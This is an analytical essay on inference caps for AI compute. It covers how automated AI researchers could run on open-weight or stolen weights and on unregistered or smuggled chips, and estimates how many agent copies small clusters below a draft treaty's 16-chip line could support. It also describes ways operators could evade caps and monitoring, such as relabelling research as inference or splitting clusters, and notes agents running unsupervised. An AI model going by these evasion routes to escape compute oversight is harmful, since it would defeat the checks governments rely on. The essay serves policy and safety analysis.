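# How far inference caps reach: open-weight models, stolen weights and unregistered chips

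## What an inference cap limits and which deployments it can miss

An inference cap is a legal or treaty limit on how much computing power may go to running AI models, as opposed to building them. It can cover all such use or only one purpose, which in most proposals is AI research. The idea gained attention in mid-2026, after more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow AI development. How well a cap could work depends largely on how much computing power it fails to cover, because evading it takes only a copy of a capable model and enough chips to run it.

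### Training, inference and automated research

A model's weights are the numbers that make it up. In training, developers pass huge quantities of data through the model and adjust the weights until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model. Someone sends in a question or task, and the chips use the weights to produce text, code or an action. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, including as many copies at once as the chips can handle. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models instead.

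Training and inference overlap. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model runs inference to attempt large numbers of problems, and the developer adjusts its weights according to the scores. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, warned in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between the two as inference and fine-tuning grow more powerful.

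*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Companies already hand parts of this work to AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at the leading firms. An automated researcher is a running copy of a model that does such work with little human help.

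If automated researchers could improve AI software without people, each improvement would yield better researchers, or more of them per chip, who would make the next improvement sooner. A software explosion occurs if progress accelerates this way with no growth in the stock of chips. Chan and colleagues point out that copies could run in parallel around the clock, for as long as compute is available, and work much faster than people. They also give reasons why the acceleration might be weaker, including shortages of compute and the difficulty of fitting new tools into a working organisation. The likelihood of a software explosion is a question for formal models, but if one happened, AI copies running on inference compute would do the research. A company with enough free chips could start fifty thousand copies over a weekend, which is far faster than it could hire that many engineers. A cap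 on inference compute limits how many copies can run at once.

Limits on training can't replace an inference cap. A ban on large training runs leaves existing models free to run in any number of copies, and extra inference can partly make up for less training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured this tradeoff on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens (word fragments) to match the scores that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with about 111,000. That is roughly fourteen times the inference for a tenth of the training, though Ruiloba Portilla's summary figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude would make it twenty-five. For models from every period in the data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, so Ruiloba Portilla still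 thinks training thresholds are worth having. It seems harder to dismiss the possibility that developers use cheap inference to produce training data for the next model, though the evidence for this is circumstantial.

### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July by employees of frontier AI companies, brought these questions into politics. Its signatories, who later numbered more than 1,300, included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,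 and Meta*, presented the request as preparation for a slowdown that might never be needed.

The letter contains no cap or other policy instrument. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the letter offered too little justification and called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. Under the institute's own reading of the term, regulators would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it reasons to move compute and staff out of those activities and into inference for users, new applications or safety research.

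So the institute wants to shift compute from internal research to customer inference. Much of that research is also inference, and both uses can run the same model on identical chips.

### Forms a cap could take

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes a minimum share of compute for customer inference rather than a maximum. In its example, a frontier company would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on inference for outside customers. Another 25 per cent would go to safety research conducted in the open, leaving about 5 per cent for private work on capabilities, including training, experiments and running automated researchers. The minimum therefore limits the compute available for everything else, and setting it at 100 per cent would amount to a pause.

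The openness rule is meant to keep auditors from having to argue with companies over what counts as safety research, an argument they would probably lose. The group expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most projects mix the two and the company knows more than the auditor. A company that has to publish the results and most of the code gains little by cheating, because it would pay for capabilities work that also benefits every competitor. Even so, the group assumes in its modelling that safety work advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent on them would.

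A 70 per cent floor would reverse present practice. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the filing analysed in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If compute divides roughly as spending does, Anthropic would have to more than double the share that serves customers.

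Companies would look for ways round the floor, and the AI Futures Project describes some of them. A firm could sell inference to a friendly outside company, have that company generate training data, and buy the data back. It could also train on logs of customers' sessions. The group would forbid both and give auditors the same access as a privileged employee, so they could check whether "external" inference really is external. As an alternative to limiting the compute used for research, it suggests allowing companies to do research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

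In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero would limit research compute directly. Each company would face a hard annual cap on its total research and development compute, a tax that rises as the company nears the cap, and a separate limit on any single training run. Calero targets the total because final training runs make up only about a tenth of research compute, a ratio that rests mainly on one estimate for one laboratory in one year. Most algorithmic progress happens in the other nine-tenths. A broad cap also avoids having to isolate the automated researchers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of its research compute in one week of July, so a limit on that work alone would have left the other 88 per cent untouched.

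Calero acknowledges that a company could evade the limits by relabelling research as "inference", or by splitting into several companies with a cap each. The limit on single training runs partly guards against relabelling, since a giant training run is hard to pass off as something else. A fleet of automated researchers is much easier to pass off, because running it already is inference. Calero also suggests taxing the deployment of the most capable models to slow job losses, but concedes that open-weight models limit the tax, because customers would switch to running those models themselves if it were too high.

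*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) focuses more on who checks a cap than on its size. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's frontier laboratories, with read-only access to work logs, code, internal messages and records of chip use. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. They would also track how much compute goes to internal inference, and could limit how long agents work unattended. The paper compares them to the inspectors who counted warheads at Soviet and American bases, and argues that the plan needs no new technology.

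These inference caps are all proposals. The laws and codes that use compute thresholds apply them to training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. An American executive order, since revoked, required reports for training above 10²⁶ operations. Ansari's later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), compares these two instruments with Britain's voluntary code and finds that none of the three addresses inference. The EU Act does apply to models that a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out what that means for running them. Ruiloba Portilla observes that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would halt work towards superintelligence, relies on three thresholds that all concern training.

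### What has to hold for a cap to bind

Each of these schemes works on a given chip only if three conditions are met. The enforcing body must know that the chip exists and where it is. It must have some leverage over the operator, such as a licence it can withdraw or a treaty partner who will act. And it must be able to tell restricted work from permitted work once the chip is running.

Chips that meet the requirement of a known location and operator are registered compute. Chips that an agreement's monitors don't see are dark compute, a term the AI Futures Project uses in discussing an international slowdown. Choussat and Khoja think large hidden projects would be hard to sustain, because so few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could subtract the compute that countries have declared from the total in the makers' production and sales records, then check the result against satellite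 images and electricity data. This would show how many chips are missing, but inspectors would still have to find them, and satellite images would show little if the chips were spread over thousands of small sites.

Much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, so a cap that applied only to those laboratories would miss it. Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb far more of this compute within a few years. Extending the cap to everyone else would mean dealing with cloud providers, universities, ordinary businesses and foreign governments, and a regulator's power over these varies enormously.

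Of the things an inference cap requires, registration helps least with telling workloads apart. A customer who asks a model to debug a neural network produces much the same traffic as an automated researcher doing the same inside the laboratory. Technical work on verification treats the problem in stages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concerns evidence of what a cluster actually computed, and leaves open which workloads a regulator should allow and whether the declared ones comply. Chan and colleagues count the division of compute as relatively straightforward for a company to track. That helps somewhat if the company is honest or has an on-site inspector. Otherwise, outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own labels.

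Visibility also depends on who is looking, so an estimate of "hidden" compute means little unless it specifies whom the compute is hidden from. An accelerator that reached China through a chain of shell companies may be missing from every US government record but sit in a data centre that Chinese officials know well. If China joined a cap and declared the data centre, the same chip would become registered compute. A coalition, meaning the set of states that adopt and enforce a cap, therefore sees more as it gains members, provided the new members report honestly. A government that conceals a project from its treaty partners still knows where its chips are, but a rack of second-hand cards in a private workshop may be unknown to any government.

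### How far the existing tools reach

Ansari's *Beyond Training* is the broadest survey of the mechanisms regulators could use at the inference stage, and it covers twenty. Six monitor a service's activity, for example by counting the tokens in each query. Seven help verify that such records are true, and seven intervene, for example with rate limits, sandboxes or an off-switch. Ansari used product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to judge how ready each mechanism is.

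Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a commercial basis. Providers meter tokens to bill customers and limit traffic to share out scarce chips. Of the other five, Ansari expects two within a few years, thinks two need long research, and calls one speculative. The rating shows only that a major provider runs the underlying technology today. Ansari separately scored how each mechanism would fare against someone determined to cheat, considering adversaries of three levels of capability in four roles: developer, operator, user, and someone who retrains the model.

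Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty measures adequate against an unsophisticated user, but against a state that operates the model itself, he rates seventeen inadequate and only three partial: secure hardware that attests to what it ran, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. The case for rate limits is that even a state must go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. But a government that runs automated researchers for its own use has no customers to reach, so rate limits would do very little to enforce an inference cap on it.

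These scores are one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed on five and was one step stricter on the other two. But the finding about states depends little on the exact scores, because nearly all the mechanisms are built into the provider's platform, and a state that hosts its own copy of a model doesn't use that platform.

The same reasoning applies to much smaller operators. Ansari rated commercial services and treated consumer hardware and independently hosted open-weight models as a gap in coverage. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine has no provider to count tokens, suspend an account or respond to a regulator, and can also retrain the model to remove its developer's restraints. In Ansari's account the fallback is to control the chips, which again depends on someone knowing where they are.

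### Six kinds of capacity that may escape

The gaps fall into six cases, which differ in what the enforcing body lacks and in who else may know about the chips.

| Capacity | What the enforcing body lacks | Who may know of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters too small to register | A record of the chips | The owner and seller, perhaps no government |
| Open-weight models | A provider that controls access to the model | Varies: the chips may be registered or private |
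| Smuggled accelerators in China | A record of where exported chips ended up | The buyers, and possibly Beijing |
| Countries outside the cap | Legal power over the operator | The host government, and often everyone else |
| Stolen frontier weights in a state's data centres | Power over a state that is itself the operator | The state, and possibly foreign intelligence services |
| A deliberately hidden project | Knowledge of the chips and of the work | The state that hides them |

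The six cases overlap, so adding up their capacity would count some of it more than once. If a government ran stolen weights on smuggled chips in a country that never signed the agreement, that capacity would be counted three times.

Stocks of chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, counted here in dense 8-bit operations per second. ("Dense" means that the count ignores a shortcut by which chips skip over zeros.) Dividing a stock's H100e by the amount one running copy of a model needs gives the number of automated researchers the stock can run, which is the quantity that matters for a software explosion. The unit has a known bias. Epoch AI's Jason Li found, in a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights*, that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing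 capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so two stocks with the same H100e figure can support quite different numbers of agents, depending on their hardware.

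## How many automated researchers a stock of chips can run

The number of copies of a model that a chip can run is the number of tokens the chip produces per second divided by the number each copy uses per second.

copies running = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

Chipmakers publish operations per second rather than tokens per second, so the first speed has to be estimated. For each token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it uses. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, on any one token. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, and the share of their rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic is called the utilisation.

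tokens per second per chip ≈ operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

An H100 is rated at about 2×10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations per second. At an assumed 10 per cent utilisation, it performs 2×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs 10¹¹ operations per token, so the chip produces 2,000 tokens per second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, one chip runs 40 copies and ten thousand chips run 400,000. If a model needs ten times as many operations per token, the chip produces 200 tokens per second and runs four copies, so ten thousand chips run 40,000.

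A copy that writes 50 tokens per second without a break produces 4.3 million tokens a day. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on AI, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. At 100 tokens per second, the chip would run half as many copies, each working twice as fast, so its total output would be the same.

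### Measured throughput

The 10 per cent in the illustration covers several losses. A chip first processes the whole input in parallel, and its arithmetic speed limits this stage. It then writes the output one token at a time, fetching the model's weights from memory for each token, so memory speed becomes the limit. The chip also stores intermediate results for all the text so far, called the KV cache, and rereads them for every new token. This cache gets large when an agent has worked on a large program for hours.

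Epoch AI modelled these steps for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. It calibrated its calculations against 111 real runs of the preceding version, Kimi K2.5. The fit implied that the chips reach about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. Epoch estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s produces about 400,000 output tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

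That is roughly 5,600 tokens per second per chip. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s by the end of 2025, and they made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, so each counts as about 2.5 H100e. Dividing 5,600 by 2.5 gives about 2,200 tokens per second per H100e, close to the illustration's 2,000.

The agreement disappears with longer inputs. Epoch AI estimates that those chips together could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 and only 500 million with 128,000. At 50 tokens per second per copy, that is about 47, 14 and one copy per H100e.

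The last figure is probably too low for real agents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips process the whole input afresh for every request, but an agent sends mostly the same text at each turn, and the operator can cache the intermediate results. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX*, a benchmark built on coding sessions, that agents reuse more than 95 per cent of this cache. They consider tests with fixed input lengths inaccurate for such work.

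Counting agents directly is better. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded coding sessions to find the largest number of simultaneous agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports results at 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent, on either side of the illustration's 50. The test model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. A GB300 served 57.5 agents and an older H200 served 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory, so it still served 1.4 agents per H100e, while the GB300 served about 23, a sixteenfold difference.

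The connections between chips explain part of this gap. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tested an older DeepSeek model at a high speed per user. It got up to 4.4 times as much output per chip from GB200s linked in a rack of 72 as from closely related B200s in groups of eight. An operator whose chips sit in scattered eight-chip servers should expect far fewer agents than the H100e total suggests. Software also affects output. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, which Epoch AI estimates raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

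The developers of the best closed models don't publish their size, so the hardware each copy needs has to be estimated indirectly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects how many agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, equivalent to 4.2 full-time jobs, so the range corresponds to roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A frontier agent therefore needs roughly 11 to 57 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent, and a GB300 could run between one and five frontier agents.

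The table applies these rates to 100,000 H100e, with every chip running agents. Its last row assumes that frontier models have the same cost disadvantage on older chips, which nobody appears to have measured.

| Model and hardware | Copies per H100e | Copies on 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 50 billion active parameters | 40 | 4 million |
| Illustration, ten times the cost per token | 4 | 400,000 |
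| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 racks | 23 | 2.3 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | 1.4 | 140,000 |
| Frontier model on GB300 racks | 0.4 to 2 | 40,000 to 200,000 |
| Frontier model on H200s | 0.025 to 0.12 | 2,500 to 12,000 |

### The memory floor

The formula fails for very small stocks, because the chips' memory must hold all the weights before even one copy can run. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so a trillion parameters fill about 1,000 GB. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the weights alone need thirteen H100s, and in practice sixteen, since the usual server has eight. If this trillion-parameter model had 50 billion active parameters, the formula would give 200 copies for five H100s, which couldn't hold even one. A GB300 has 288 GB, so four are enough for the weights.

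All the copies of a model on a set of chips share one set of weights, but each needs its own working memory, or cache. Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens of text, or roughly 4.5 GB for 128,000. A hundred agents with contexts that long would need 450 GB in total. Kimi's design already compresses the cache, which requires about four times as much arithmetic in the part of the model that uses it.

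Running the first copy also takes far more computing resources than adding another to the same chips, because the chips must fetch the same weights whether they serve one copy or hundreds. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, before the calibration, a GB200 rack generates about 1,150 tokens per second when it serves a single copy of Kimi K2.6 and about 670,000 when it serves 870 copies. A small operator needs a minimum number of chips to start, and gets little output from each one unless there is enough work to keep them busy.

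Memory beyond the minimum can still raise throughput. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 racks as on GB200 racks. It attributes the gain to the GB300's 50 per cent larger memory, which allows an arrangement of the model that doesn't fit on GB200s.

Operators can reduce the minimum number of chips a model needs by compressing its weights. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, a trillion parameters fill 500 GB and fit on seven H100s, and at 2 bits they would fit on four. The chips also fetch fewer bytes per token, so the model usually runs faster. Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, gain further because, unlike H100s, they do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit.

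Compression lowers quality because it rounds the weights. Rounding to 4 bits usually does little harm, especially if the developer trained the model to tolerate it, but at 3 or 2 bits the damage tends to become obvious. Small losses could matter more in research than in chat, since an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. For example, an agent that can't repair its mistakes completes a hundred steps in 37 per cent of attempts if it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, but in only 13 per cent if it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. Epoch AI already assumes 4-bit weights in its figures for Kimi K2.6, so applying the saving to them again would count it twice.

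### Why copies differ in worth

Li and Bye count each continuously running session as one agent and compare agents with workers by hours alone, though the quality of those hours varies. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organization's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Someone limited to open-weight models would have a weaker model than the best of these.

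A weaker model can make up some of the difference by reasoning for longer, but the extra reasoning draws on the same stock of chips. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the weaker model needs fourteen times as many tokens, so if both models generate tokens at the same speed, fourteen copies of it would do the work of one copy of the stronger model.

One line of research may also occupy many sessions. Quilici and colleagues describe it as normal for coding agents to start bursts of sub-agents to handle parts of a task. If every working session needs a second one to check its results, the number of working sessions halves. Human supervision is harder to expand. A secret project with fifty trusted staff, each able to follow twenty agents closely, could supervise a thousand agents, and the other hundred thousand would have to run unsupervised or be reviewed by more AI. Copies of one model also have the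 same knowledge and blind spots, so the thousandth copy on a problem probably adds much less than the tenth.

How much to subtract for all this is a matter of judgement, and the agents' speed and long hours are reasons to adjust upward. It seems safer to treat the table's figures as numbers of sessions than as numbers of researchers.

### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. It also lists the fixed supply of compute as a major obstacle to explosive progress, because it limits how many experiments can run in parallel.

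Experiments at today's AI companies take a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025 and split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and development and serving customers. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers (an illustrative figure), half of its compute would give each of them about 435 H100e, and most of that would probably go to experiments rather than final training runs.

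Automated researchers would each have far less compute for experiments. Suppose a project with 100,000 H100e in GB300 racks uses a tenth of them to run agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It can run 230,000 agents, leaving each about 0.4 H100e for experiments. If it uses half its chips for agents instead, it can run five times as many, each with about 0.04 H100e. With a frontier model, a tenth of the chips would run 4,000 to 20,000 agents, each with 4.5 to 22 H100e for experiments.

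A count that assumes every chip is running copies is therefore an upper bound, and a project that reached it would have no chips left for experiments. How much a project loses by running few experiments depends on whether good research can do without them, which is disputed.

### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3 per cent of the global stock. Dividing 660,000 by 0.03 gives a world total of about 22 million H100e. Since "roughly 3 per cent" could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5, the total could lie between 19 million and 26 million.

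Another Epoch AI estimate is close to this. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Of these, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The underlying database, *AI Chip Sales*, covers the largest designers of dedicated AI accelerators and doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service. It leaves out gaming cards, which can also run models.

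The stock roughly tripled during 2025 and has kept growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips totaling 2 million H100e, nearly a tenth of the total sold by the end of 2025. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the latest annual rate Epoch AI has published, it would reach about 57 million H100e by the end of the year.

The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculated the first figure by combining chip sales with an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The ratio between the two means the average H100e could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, because newer chips suit the work better.

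A hidden stock of old chips gains nothing from this. If it could run 3 per cent of the world's agents at the start of such a year, its share would fall to about 0.65 per cent by the end. The number of agents it can run may still grow, because better software reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Forethought estimated in 2025 that this efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, an operator with no new chips could run four times as many equally capable copies after a year, provided the improved software was available.

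## Consumer cards and clusters too small to register: the 16-chip line in a draft treaty

A rule requiring owners to register chips needs a minimum size, because no government could track every graphics card. Hardware below the minimum lawfully escapes an inference cap. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, sets the minimum at 16 H100e. MIRI chose that number mainly to stop large training runs, and it restrains inference much less.

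### The draft's limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three limits on training. Training a model with more than 10²² operations would require advance reporting and approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and using more than 10²⁴ would be banned. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, would have a separate ceiling of 10²³, including for models that predate the treaty. These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, took about three times the 10²⁴ ceiling to train, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at that ceiling costs around a million dollars.

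To make the limits enforceable, the draft treaty would give each state 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100e, register it and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building total exactly 16 H100e, so they would not have to be registered unless a third were added. The draft rates the H100 in 16-bit operations rather than 8-bit, but one H100 is one unit either way.

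Owners of clusters below the 16-chip line may keep them at home or at work, but may not link them into larger ones, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments promise only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, intended to mean sales of more than one H100e, and to spot new clusters. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so buying a single gaming card would attract no attention.

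### Why the authors chose sixteen

The 16-chip line follows largely from the treaty's training limits. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half its rated speed, performs about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations per second. It would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in 7.3 days, 10²³ in 73 days, and the outright ban at 10²⁴ after two years of continuous running. MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks someone might detect it. Scher and colleagues think the training such a cluster could do in a realistic time is probably acceptable, provided that the treaty's ban on research into better AI methods holds.

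The 16-chip line is also meant to leave households alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI compares a set of that size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The bandwidth test is also meant to exclude households, since 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

The difficulty of detecting small clusters is a reason to set the line higher. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which is unremarkable for a small business, and satellites wouldn't help find them. Investigators would have to rely on owners' own reports, dealers' sales records, sting operations, informers and offers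 to buy the chips. Under the draft's timetable, states would register all clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the remaining clusters, down to 16, would take until the second year, and single chips would never be registered.

MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Clusters of between 16 and 100 H100e would be illegal to hide but hard to find, so an estimate of unregistered capacity that counts only clusters below the 16-chip line would be too low.

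### What one unregistered cluster can run

The rates for converting chips into running copies of a model apply directly to 16 H100e. The table also shows 64 H100e, a size one critic of the draft preferred.

| Model and hardware | Copies on 16 H100e | Copies on 64 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro at the GB300 rate | 370 | 1,500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro at the H200 rate | 22 | 90 |
| Frontier model at the GB300 rate | 6 to 32 | 26 to 130 |
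| Frontier model at the H200 rate | 0.4 to 2 | 1.6 to 8 |

The GB300 figures are too high because they assume racks of 72 linked chips. Such a rack equals about 180 H100e, so its owner would have to register it, and the draft names the similar GB200 rack as an example of a covered cluster. Someone who stays under the line can have only six GB300s, which lose much of the gain from linking. The largest such gain that SemiAnalysis measured was a factor of 4.4. Dividing 370 by 4.4 gives about 84, so the figure for six GB300s is probably between 84 and 370.

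Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run DeepSeek V4 Pro. They hold 1,280 GB between them, and the model fills 800 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The remaining 480 GB would hold the working memory of about a hundred agents with long contexts, if each agent needs as much as it would with Kimi K2.6. Speed would limit the number of agents before memory did. An H100 reads its memory more slowly than an H200, so sixteen H100s could probably run somewhat fewer than 22 agents.

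Twenty-two agents running nonstop work as many hours as 92 full-time employees. That is a remarkable amount of labour for a private person with half a million dollars, but tiny for an AI research project, and running all 22 leaves no chips for experiments. If the owner gave half the cluster to experiments, 11 agents would share eight H100e, or about 0.7 each.

A serious project would need many such clusters. Matching 100,000 H100e would take 6,250 of them, which would cost about $3.1 billion in 2025 prices and require thousands of sites and people to look after them. The draft forbids an owner to split a large cluster in this way, but its tests for what counts as one cluster suit training better than inference. Chips in a conventional training run must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas copies of a finished model can work separately and send each other text. A copy that writes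 50 tokens per second produces roughly 200 bytes per second, so a link at the 25-gigabit limit could carry the output of more than 15 million copies. Two sites that cooperate like this would count as one cluster only under the rule about working on the same job, and an inspector would have to show that they were doing so.

### What the draft says about inference

The draft deliberately does not restrict most inference. People could keep using models that existed before the treaty, including those trained far above its ceiling. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations as of mid-2025. They note that many of these would already be openly available, and they don't think anyone could stop people from running them.

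One safeguard they suggest shows how much training shaped the design. With the methods of 2025, training needed much more bandwidth between chips than inference did, so inspectors could replace a data centre's fast cables with slow ones, and it could still run models but not train them. This would do very little to enforce a cap on inference, because the data centre could still run automated researchers.

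The draft treaty's commentary acknowledges the gap. It states that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. As of August 2025, according to the commentary, existing models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to advance superintelligence substantially through inference. The commentary describes the difficulty of monitoring inference as unclear, but warns that it would grow the longer capabilities advanced before a treaty, and that monitoring might become impossible. It adds that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control both training and inference, by more invasive means.

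The draft's position depended on inference adding little to AI research. A little over a year later, that assumption looks out of date for the leading companies' own models. In July, Anthropic attributed 12 per cent of research compute to AI-driven research, which is hard to reconcile with models contributing little. People presumably still direct a large part of the work, since no model in Epoch AI's November test met the standard for an employee. This evidence does not settle whether the assumption still holds for the models that the owner of a private cluster can download.

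In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the draft treaty, points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte and thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could "very likely" run on an unmonitored cluster. He includes models that can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. If such a model's weights leaked or its developer published them, governments would have to consolidate and monitor even small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Preventing anyone from training the model would be far easier.

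The draft's ban on research offers some protection because it applies to clusters of any size. An automated researcher looking for better training methods on sixteen chips would violate it. But the draft's enforcement measures target people. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, which is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. Twenty-two agents in a rented office have no employment records to check, and the one or two people who run them may never have worked in AI.

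### Gaming cards and large-memory desktops

Most of the computing capacity below the line is in ordinary PCs. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, counts 11.2 million graphics cards shipped for desktop PCs in the third quarter of 2026. The previous quarter's 12.5 million was the highest since early 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*. I-Connect007 reported 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, and about 11.4 million shipped in the first quarter of 2026, which brings the total for the four quarters to nearly 47 million.

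The number of cards in use is less certain. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, forecast an installed base of 152 million by 2029. Peddie's later *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* raises the forecast to 193 million by 2030. A base of 170 million today would equal about three and a half years of shipments, which seems reasonable for hardware that people replace every few years.

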